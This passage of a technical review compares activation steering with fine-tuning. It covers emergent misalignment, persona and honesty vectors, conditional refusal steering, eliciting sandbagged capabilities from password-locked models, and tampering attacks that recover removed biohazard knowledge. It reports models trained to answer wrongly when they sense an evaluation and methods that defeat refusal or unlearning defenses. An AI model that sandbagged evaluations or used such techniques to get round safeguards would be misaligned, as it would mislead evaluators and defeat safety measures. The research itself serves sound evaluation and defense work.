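Earlier findings give some reason to expect a steering vector to reproduce this misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and found that even a rank-one LoRA update could cause it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar misalignment directions in the activations of separately fine-tuned models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress the behavior in another. But a rank-one update is not a fixed vector, as we saw, so these findings don't show that steering can cause the misalignment.

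In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce this common direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the three kinds of advice. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

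Replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads during generation with those the base model computed for the same text reduced the share of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model, from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports model, and from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model. Replacing random heads in the same layers changed the rates by at most about 5 percentage points. The test used only nine questions. The method also needs a finished fine-tuned model, because it is a partial version of the overwriting procedure described earlier.

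Comparing activation shifts is another way to judge whether one vector could be enough. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded how the activations changed on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. Using the mean training shift and the 128 main directions in which the training shifts varied, they reconstructed the shifts on evaluation prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

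Fine-tuning therefore changed the two sets of activations in related ways, but a single vector would miss much of the change. The similarity rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues used more directions. Even a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a shift's squared length unexplained. The reconstruction worked better for evaluation prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts.

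They then added only the mean training shift to the original model's activations. This moved the activations closer in direction to the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer, but not always at the last layer. Because this test compared activations, it doesn't show whether the steered model would give misaligned answers.

### Steering with the average fine-tuning shift

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues tested the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

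$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big(h_{\text{FT}}(x_i,t) - h_{\text{base}}(x_i,t)\Big),$$

where nᵢ is the number of tokens in prompt xᵢ. This is the average of the vectors that would reproduce the fine-tuned activations exactly. They added three times v at layers 22 to 25 of the original model and gave it harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. Only harmful answers that were also coherent counted.

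On StrongREJECT, the rate was 0.0% for the original model, 19.8% after fine-tuning and 23.3% with steering. On HEx-PHI, the rates were 0.0%, 28.7% and 35.3%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate on both benchmarks. The table gives more StrongREJECT results, in percent.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
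|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | insecure code | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | secure code | 0.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | insecure code | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | insecure code | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | insecure code | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.4 |

The effect depended strongly on steering strength. In a separate test at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, the misalignment rate was 0.3% at strength 1, 8.6% at strength 2, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. Only 4 of the 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent, so the zero does not mean the model became safe again.

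Strength 1 is the most natural setting for imitating fine-tuning, because it adds the average shift that fine-tuning caused. Adding it at 16 layers overcounts that shift, since each layer's average already includes the effects of changes in earlier layers. Yet only one answer was harmful, compared with 62 from the fine-tuned model, so the average shift left out something important. For instance, it came only from coding prompts and did not include changes that arise while the fine-tuned model writes its answer.

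The choice of layers also affected the rate. At strength 3, it was 10.2% for layers 19 to 23, 14.4% for layers 21 to 24, 33.5% for layers 22 to 25, and 0.3% for layers 24 and 25. Cao and colleagues conclude from the last figure that steering higher layers doesn't cause misalignment, but in that test they also steered only two layers instead of four or five.

The 33.5% also differs from the 23.3% in the main comparison, although both are listed with the same model, benchmark, layers and strength. This unexplained gap is about three times the steered model's lead over the fine-tuned one, so we can't be confident that steering makes Qwen3.5-27B more harmful than fine-tuning does, as measured by StrongREJECT. The leads for the Llama model and Qwen2.5-Coder are much larger.

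Cao and colleagues also found that the steered models' harmful answers contained less unnecessary code. On a 0–100 scale, unnecessary code averaged 40 in the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B's harmful answers to StrongREJECT and 11 in the steered model's. In one example, the fine-tuned model put a fabricated political story inside a Python template, while the steered model wrote ordinary prose. The researchers describe the steered answers as more coherent and easier to act on, but they base this on selected examples.

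### Why exceeding the fine-tuned model is also a mismatch

When steering stands in for fine-tuning, a higher rate of harmful answers than the fine-tuned model's is an error, just as a lower rate would be, even though it shows how dangerous steering can be. The fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder gave harmful answers to 21.7% of requests and the steered version to 57.5%, so the two must have differed on at least 35.8% of requests. The rates are close for Qwen3.5-27B, but Cao and colleagues still found requests that the fine-tuned model refused and the steered model fulfilled.

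Using these vectors to predict the effects of fine-tuning would have led to errors in both directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, we would have expected a large rise in harmful answers to StrongREJECT, but fine-tuning lowered the rate slightly. For secure code, we would have expected fine-tuning to be harmless, but it raised the rate from zero to 9.9%. A different steering strength could bring the rates closer in the Llama model, but we would first need to know the fine-tuned model's rate to choose it.

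Even if steering and fine-tuning produced misaligned behavior at the same rate, the kinds of misbehavior might differ. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. For example, one might be deceptive and another hostile.

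StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of direct requests for harmful help, so the steered models' high scores may mostly reflect a loss of refusal rather than emergent misalignment, which is broader. Betley and colleagues stress that their models could still refuse such requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

Results from other steering studies differ on how far the effects spread. According to Cao and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that their vectors generalized only partly across domains. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimized vectors to make a model write vulnerable code, and these vectors also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Differences in how researchers make the vectors may explain the conflicting results. The secure-code vector had no effect at the same strength and layers as the insecure-code vector, so the misalignment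 is not just damage from adding any large vector.

Examples in the prompt might also stand in for fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues (2025) report that narrow harmful examples can make a model broadly misaligned without changing its weights. To show that the examples have the same effect in the prompt as in fine-tuning, one would have to fine-tune the same model on them and compare its answers with the prompted model's, question by question.

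### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

All the vectors Cao and colleagues used came from fine-tuned models. Nadaf instead looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then processed that answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answer's words were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and extracted up to four main directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

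The directions overlapped strongly across the four subjects, which suggests that the model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way in all of them. To test whether they matter, Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of Q are the directions, each activation h becomes

$$h - QQ^\top h,$$

which is the removal of a single direction from earlier, extended to several. Nadaf switched off the removal before testing, so the test measured only what the weights had learned. The share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares this with related interventions.

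| Intervention | Misaligned (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size instead | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| Remove the subspace from a finished model's activations | 17.7 | 27.9 |

In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the leading direction at each of the three layers of the original model, without fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.3% when the added vector was 0.15 times the length of a typical activation, 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. A random vector had no effect at any of these lengths. At 0.50, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent.

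Steering with this direction can produce broad misalignment on open-ended questions, which is closer to the effect of narrow fine-tuning than compliance with harmful requests is. A strength between 0.25 and 0.30 would probably match the fine-tuned model's average misalignment rate of 27.7%. But at 0.30, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of the eight standard questions, by 36 points on average. Nobody has tested whether a lower strength would match the rate on each question.

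### Why blocking the weight gradient does nothing

It may seem odd that removing a subspace from the activations prevented misalignment while removing it from the weight gradient had no effect. The earlier formula for the change in a layer's output, when training changes its weights W by ΔW and its input x by Δx, offers an explanation. Along a direction u, the change is

$$u^\top \Delta W\,(x+\Delta x) + u^\top W\,\Delta x.$$

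Removing u from the gradient prevents the weight update from directly changing the layer's output along u. But training can still change the layer's input, and the original weights can turn that change into a change in the output along u.

For example, suppose the original layer writes 2a along u, where a is an activation from an earlier layer. If fine-tuning raises a from 1 to 3, the output along u rises from 2 to 6, even though no updated weight writes in that direction. Removing u from the activations would set the output along u to zero both before and after fine-tuning. In the reinforcement learning runs described earlier, most of the change in a representative layer also came through weights that had barely changed.

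Nadaf similarly suggests that fine-tuning reaches the subspace indirectly, but did not measure this route. The comparison is also weakened because the activation experiments trained seven types of weight matrix, while the gradient experiments trained only the two that write to the residual stream. Each experiment had its own control, so this difference doesn't invalidate either result.

Timing also mattered, because removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The model may express its misalignment in other directions too, or removal may be less effective at that stage. Three attempts to edit the subspace out of a model's weights after training also failed, although Nadaf judged these by probabilities rather than written answers.

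The successful intervention had a serious drawback, because the model no longer learned to give the bad advice in its training data. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had required the rate of bad advice to stay within 5 points of its normal level, but it fell from 90.2% to zero. This is a concern because the intervention may prevent the model from representing any bad character, including one it needs to portray in fiction. Nadaf did not test this in the affected model.

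Some of the measurements are also hard to interpret. The same alignment score determined both broad misalignment and the narrow behavior, so an intervention that made every answer more aligned would automatically remove both. The random subspace used as a control probably carried far less of the model's activity than the extracted one, so a fairer control would remove a different subspace that carries as much. All the results come from one model and from LoRA training.

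### Forecasting misalignment from the first training step

If fine-tuning stays close to the linearized model, its first step should indicate where it is heading. Nadaf tested this using pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to questions unrelated to the training data. The margin M is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. With the Adam optimizer, the first weight update points along

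$$u = -\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(\theta_0)\big),$$

where L is the loss on the fine-tuning data and θ₀ stands for the original weights. The forecast for each question is ∇M(θ₀)·u, which is how fast the margin would rise if the model moved in that direction.

Insecure code gave a higher forecast than the same code with an educational framing in 69% of the question groups. The forecasts also had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual rise in each group's margin, after both 20 and 375 steps. The correlation at step 375 is only limited evidence of long-range forecasting, because almost all the change happened early. For insecure code, the average margin had risen by 37.4 at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375.

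The forecast is also a poor way to tell dangerous data from safe data. The difference between insecure and educational code was only about 7% as large as what they had in common, and ordinary helpful conversations gave a higher forecast than either. The forecast from one dataset predicted the movement caused by the other nearly as well. The forecast mainly identifies questions on which the model's preferences are easy to move, whatever the training data.

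The written answers did not match the forecast either. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on educational code. Early movement in the margin therefore does not necessarily mean that visible misalignment will follow. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that visible misalignment appears late also supports this.

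Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations on each evaluation prompt to predict how aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment between prompts. But they were fitted to scores from models that had already been fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show that activations alone could replace a training run on new data.

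### Adding a persona vector during training

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to use one to counter an unwanted trait. The first subtracts the vector while the model writes. The second, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during fine-tuning, the weights change less to produce it.

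A simple case shows why this could work. Suppose the vector v enters at a layer with a trainable bias, and ordinary fine-tuning would end with the bias at b*. If we add cv during training and training finds the same best solution, then

$$b + cv = b^*, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = b^* - cv.$$

Removing the vector leaves the ordinary fine-tuned model minus cv, so in this ideal case preventative steering is exactly equivalent to subtracting cv after training. Real fine-tuning often leaves biases unchanged and alters many layers at once, so the equivalence can only be approximate.

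The formula also predicts that steering *away* from a trait during training, with a negative c, makes the trait stronger afterwards. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) observed this in a 7-billion-parameter model, where steering away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%. Removing a direction, rather than subtracting a fixed amount along it, has a different effect. In the simple case, the bias along v then doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and training leaves it unchanged.

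In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on data that encouraged sycophancy or made-up facts raised the scores for those traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest preventative steering lowered sycophancy to 28–76%, depending on the model, but made-up facts stayed at 70–95%. They tested subtraction during writing only on the original models, so their experiment can't show whether it would have worked better on the fine-tuned ones.

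The vector for made-up facts barely affected the trait it was supposed to prevent but had a much larger effect on refusal. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers 61% to 91% of the time without the vector and 4% to 22% of the time with the strongest steering. Fine-tuning on made-up facts seems to have weakened refusal, and the vector largely reversed this.

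This side effect happened to be useful, but others were not. On Llama 3.1 8B, preventative steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%. The models' general knowledge scores changed little throughout, so checking only capability and the target trait would have missed the changes in refusal. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

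Reducing a trait by steering also doesn't guarantee the behavior that good training would produce. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model objected to users in 16% of the cases where it should have, and steering against sycophancy raised this to only 20%. Steering with a direction made from trained models' constructive objections raised it to 39%, but unwarranted objections also rose, from 1% to 5%.

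### Steering a misaligned model back

Steering might also undo the effects of fine-tuning. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, extracted an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on risky financial advice to misalign it. They steered the misaligned copy toward honesty with two methods, both of which changed an activation only if its position along the honesty direction was below a threshold. One method moved the activation to a fixed target, and the other moved it by an amount that grew with its distance from the threshold.

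| Model | Misaligned answers (%) | Mean alignment (0–100) | Honesty on MASK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3 |
| Misaligned copy | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| Copy moved to a fixed target | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4 |
| Copy moved according to distance | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6 |

Steering made the fine-tuned copy more honest than the original model on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. On the broader measures, steering reversed at most about half of the damage from fine-tuning, so the copy remained worse than the original. Testing only its honesty would have made the copy look better than it was.

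The original honesty direction still works in the misaligned copy. Herbster and colleagues infer from this that fine-tuning did not rotate the direction, but the original could still work if it had rotated somewhat. To find out, they could extract a new honesty direction from the copy and compare it with the old one.

The correction can also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. In the unmodified Llama model, moving activations to the fixed target lowered MMLU accuracy from about 82% to 66%, because many activations on these questions fell below the honesty threshold. The method that took distance into account lowered it by only about three points.

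## Where does the substitution fail for other safety-relevant behaviors?

Herbster and colleagues protected ordinary answers by steering only activations that fell below a threshold. Some behaviors need a similar condition because they should occur only for certain inputs. For example, a model fine-tuned to refuse legal questions should still answer everything else, but a fixed refusal vector pushes every answer toward refusal.

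### Behavior that depends on a trigger

Conditional activation steering (CAST), introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), adds a steering vector only when the prompt calls for it. The behavior vector v produces the refusal, and a condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that should set it off. As Luo and colleagues explain, CAST compares an activation with c and steers only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold θ:

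$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h_{\text{prompt}}, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds v at every later step of the answer. With θ = 0.3, it adds the same v for prompts with similarities of 0.31 and 0.9, and nothing for a prompt with a similarity of 0.29.

CAST can fail because its check misses a prompt, or because the refusal vector doesn't work even when the check is right. If the check catches 95% of legal questions and the vector works on 90% of those, the model refuses only about 86% of all legal questions. The results also depend heavily on the choice of settings. And because CAST checks only the prompt, it can't respond to a trigger that first appears in the model's own answer, whereas a fine-tuned model might.

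Other methods vary the steering strength instead of switching steering on and off. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) scales it by the output of a trained probe, a small classifier that reads activations. *GAPS* (2026) sets the strength separately for each neuron at each step. AlphaSteer, a method for refusal, learns a full matrix that maps each activation to its own steering vector. That matrix has as many entries as a full weight matrix and can easily overfit a small dataset, so this kind of steering has little advantage left over training.

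One could test whether CAST can replace a trained trigger by fine-tuning one copy of a model to refuse legal questions and applying CAST to another copy. The comparison should count needless refusals as well as missed triggers, and include triggers worded in new ways. In one case, the backdoor that Wang and colleagues produced, a fixed vector was enough, but the base model's attention supplied the condition.

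*Undoing* a trigger is easier. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-1.5B answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85% without such a cue and 4% with one. They then replaced each activation h at a few layers with

$$h - v(v \cdot h) + t^* v,$$

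where v is a direction of length 1 that separates the two conditions and t* is the average position along v when the cue is absent. This restored 99% of the lost accuracy. A fixed edit can do this because it gives the model the same value along v whether or not the cue is there. It worked less well on a version trained to write free-form answers, where the signal was spread over many tokens. In three of four training runs, no such edit restored the accuracy without damaging the text.

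### Refusal and truthfulness

A vector that makes a model refuse or tell the truth more often may also change its answers to unrelated questions. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that a block's activations mix helpful, irrelevant and harmful features, so steering the whole block disturbs all of them. Much of this disturbance may be unnecessary, since *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that steering only 28–48% of the components before the steered layer kept 88–101% of the effect on refusal in four models.

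Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use this idea to turn a steering vector into weight edits. For each attention head's output matrix W, and for each MLP neuron's output weights, they compute

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat v\, \hat k^\top, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|},$$

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. On an input h, the edit adds λ(k̂·h) along v̂. Since k̂·h is proportional to v·Wh, the edit amplifies or weakens what the component already writes along v. A head that writes strongly toward refusal on a harmful request and hardly at all on a math problem gets a large change on the first and a small one on the second.

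The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output on an average input:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

The constants ρ and α control the size and number of the edits. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 does not change.

The researchers measured how often models refused harmful requests that came with text designed to defeat refusal, and they measured usefulness by accuracy on math, programming and commonsense questions. At equal usefulness, the edits outperformed the best steering method by an average of 17.2% on refusal and 9.8% on truthfulness. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat when the researchers also gave it harmless requests that sound risky.

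| Change to the model | Refuses harmful requests (%) | Refuses harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 60.1 |
| Steering at strength 0.5 | 60.5 | 65.8 |
| Steering at strength 1.5 | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| Weight edits | 88.1 | 66.4 |

The edited model refused about 28 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the steered one, at nearly the same rate of needless refusals. However, the edits lowered average accuracy on the three kinds of questions from 35.5% to 28.0%. In Llama 2 70B Chat, the edits raised refusal of harmful requests from 66.6% to 97.0% and lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7%, while the most effective steering strength gave 79.4% refusal and 37.9% accuracy.

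The edits differ from steering in several ways, including where they act. One of the paper's control experiments comes closer to isolating the dependence on the input. It replaces k̂ with the direction of the average input, so the edit responds to nearly every input. The table gives the score on the target behavior, then accuracy on the other questions, in percent.

| Model and behavior | Original edit | Edit using the average input |
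|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 88.2 / 28.0 | 87.9 / 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 73.2 / 40.2 | 77.5 / 34.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 57.0 / 44.4 | 55.8 / 44.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | 53.1 / 62.7 | 50.4 / 25.3 |

Responding to nearly everything lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by at least six points in three of the four cases, and by 37 points in Llama 3 8B. It made almost no difference in Gemma. So a fixed vector often has the expected side effects, but not always.

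When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on the data they had used to make the steering vectors, the trade-off between the target behavior and usefulness was much like steering's, even though fine-tuning can also learn when to act. The fine-tuned Mistral model began to refuse harmless requests and lost much of its usefulness. Rank-one LoRA changed very little.

The training data may explain this apparent counterexample to the expected mismatch. The set was small and contained only responses that showed the desired behavior, so nothing in it penalized a model for refusing too much. If it had also included ordinary questions with helpful answers, fine-tuning could have taught the model which requests to refuse, while a fixed vector would still push toward refusal on every input. The steered and fine-tuned models may also refuse different requests, even though their trade-off curves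 are similar.

### What steering benchmarks measure

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods on the simpler task of working a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. It found that simple methods outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Herbster and colleagues cite it among work in which prompting and fine-tuning did better than steering.

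A later reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), narrows that gap by using labeled data to choose which SAE feature to steer with. This method came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, so poor choices of feature may explain much of the earlier result. However, the benchmark requires the concept in every answer, which suits an intervention that acts on every input. A score close to LoRA's on this task is weak evidence about refusal, where the right change depends on the request.

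Many tests also use only one question and one answer. Herbster and colleagues cite Pres and colleagues (2024) as showing that such tests overestimate how well steering works. When Herbster and colleagues simulated conversations of five or ten turns, steering every token made the model repeat itself within and across turns. Steering only the tokens below a threshold caused much less repetition and kept the desired trait.

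### Hidden capabilities

A model may be able to do a task without showing it in an evaluation. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. When they fine-tuned these models without the password, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. The multiple-choice test MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, sometimes even those behind a different password.

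Steering did much worse in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). As Le and colleagues summarize it, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, only fine-tuning worked for code, and adding a steering vector failed on both. Le and colleagues suspected the steering method was at fault, so they tried setting the position along a direction to the value it has when the model is unlocked, as in the experiment with the evaluation cue. The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy this recovered in some of their password-locked models. Figures can exceed 100 because a steered model can be more accurate than the same model given the password.

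| Model | Set to the unlocked value | Set to zero | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 34 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 68 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 25 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 101 | 100 |

Across all 11 models, the first method recovered 94% to 101% and was never more than 6 points behind fine-tuning. Setting the position to zero, which removes the direction, came within 10 points of fine-tuning in only three of them. It was also inconsistent across models that had been through the same training. In Qwen2.5-14B, it recovered 61% on average, with a standard deviation of 43 points over three runs.

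The reason is that the lock opens only past a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position along the direction was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way between them, and then rose steeply. Zero is below that threshold, as is any position a weak steering vector would reach. Adding a vector of length 96 would move an activation from −28 to 68, so addition could work in principle. Its failure in the earlier study may be partly due to the strength and layers used.

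Le and colleagues also tried their method on models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two Mistral models but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. On their own models with locked coding ability, it recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models specialized in code, but 39% in Qwen3-4B, a general model. It also lowered Qwen3-4B's pass rate when the password was given by 22 points.

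Unlike fine-tuning, the method requires recording activations while the model is showing its full ability, which normally means knowing the password. The recordings can come from a different subject. Directions from grade-school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. But the recordings have to come from the same kind of lock. A direction from a model prompted to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing in a password-locked model. Without any recordings of unlocked behavior, recovery was about 28%.

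Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, get around this by constructing the activations from correct answers. Suppose a locked model gives options A to D scores of 2, 7, 1 and 3, and the right answer is A. The method keeps the three wrong scores and aims for a score of 12 for A, 5 above the highest of them. It does this for k questions at once and looks for a single shift x, added to the last token's activation in all of them, that moves the scores toward their targets. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to x, each small step has to satisfy

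$$J(x)\,\dot x = \dot\gamma,$$

where the dots mean rates of change and γ lists the scores. With 40 questions, this gives 160 equations for the 3,584 entries of x in Qwen2.5-7B, so there are many solutions. The most successful version uses only the five directions in which a shift changes the scores most. It then sets activations to the resulting position along the direction of the shift.

The tests covered three models, each locked once by a prompt and once by LoRA training. With 40 labeled questions, average accuracy on new ones rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for LoRA fine-tuning on the same questions and 92% for the unlocked models. On a second set of science questions, from which neither method had any examples, accuracy was 68% with this method and 73% with LoRA fine-tuning. Solving all 160 equations overfit the labeled questions, giving higher accuracy on them (92%) but only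 61% on new ones.

The gap is larger than average in some cases. On the Mistral model locked by a prompt, the method reached 69% and fine-tuning reached 88%. With only ten labeled questions, the method reached 61% on the Qwen model locked by LoRA, where fine-tuning reached 95%. But on the Mistral model locked by LoRA, the method reached 72%, while a direction from genuinely unlocked activations, applied at one layer, reached 2%.

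The constructed directions were also nearly at right angles to the genuine ones, even where both worked. Like the different vectors that Wang and colleagues trained for a single task, the constructed and genuine directions could have different effects on other inputs or after further training, but Tan and colleagues did not test either case.

Fine-tuning doesn't always work best either. The table gives accuracies, in percent, from *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which used two password-locked Mistral models and versions of them with an added defense called circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking trains a model to scramble its activations on chosen inputs.

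| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On both password-locked models, prompting did much better than training. The LoRA results varied by about 11 points between runs, so unstable training may explain the gap. An evaluator who relied on one fine-tuning run would still have underestimated these models.

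All these results come from models that were deliberately locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals acquired in training or because of reasoning in context. This caveat applies to both fine-tuning and steering.

### Does resistance to activation changes predict resistance to fine-tuning?

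Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing its weights. Perturbing activations is an incomplete test of whether the removal worked, because it leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning can rebuild a connection that the removal broke. Developers therefore can't use it as a full replacement for testing the ways that someone else might fine-tune the model.

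Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared activation changes with weight training in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove knowledge about biological hazards from Llama 3 8B Instruct, producing 65 models at different stages of removal. They then tried 11 ways to recover the knowledge. Five used prompts, one perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed later activations, and four pruned or fine-tuned the weights. The perturbation of later activations was a trained set of vectors, added at layer 5 to the activations for the text that introduced each question.

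The success of activation perturbations on a model predicted the success of prompts well, but it predicted the success of fine-tuning on biology texts less well. In an analysis of which models were vulnerable to which methods, the main pattern separated this kind of fine-tuning from all the other methods. The success rates of the prompting methods correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while those of the methods that changed activations or weights were generally less correlated.

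The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge for four of the removal methods. Guessing would give 25%. "Tampering" covers changes to activations and weights.

| Removal method | After removal | Best prompting method | Best tampering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU, which disrupts activations on hazardous text | 26 | 34 | 57 |
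| RMU with training against activation perturbations | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Training RMU models to withstand activation perturbations did not make them more resistant to tampering overall. Tampering raised accuracy by 31 points without that training and by 32 with it. Circuit-breaking did very well in tests that used only prompts, but tampering recovered most of the knowledge. TAR resisted tampering best, though its models could barely hold a conversation.

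On six of the eight methods, fine-tuning for one step on 64 texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Those texts came from a set of harmless biology papers, so the training can't have retaught the hazardous facts, which must still have been in the weights.

Part of the mismatch may come from the data, because the researchers used multiple-choice questions to make their activation perturbations and scientific papers for fine-tuning. All 65 models also come from one base model, and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text produced results that differed from those of fine-tuning on biology and resembled those of some prompting methods. Resistance to tests that need less compute may therefore be a better guide to accidental damage from later training than to a deliberate attempt to recover the knowledge.

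A broader benchmark, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the pessimistic reading. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering with weights or activations, tuning the settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. Defenses added during safety training largely failed. The most damaging method was usually a form of fine-tuning.

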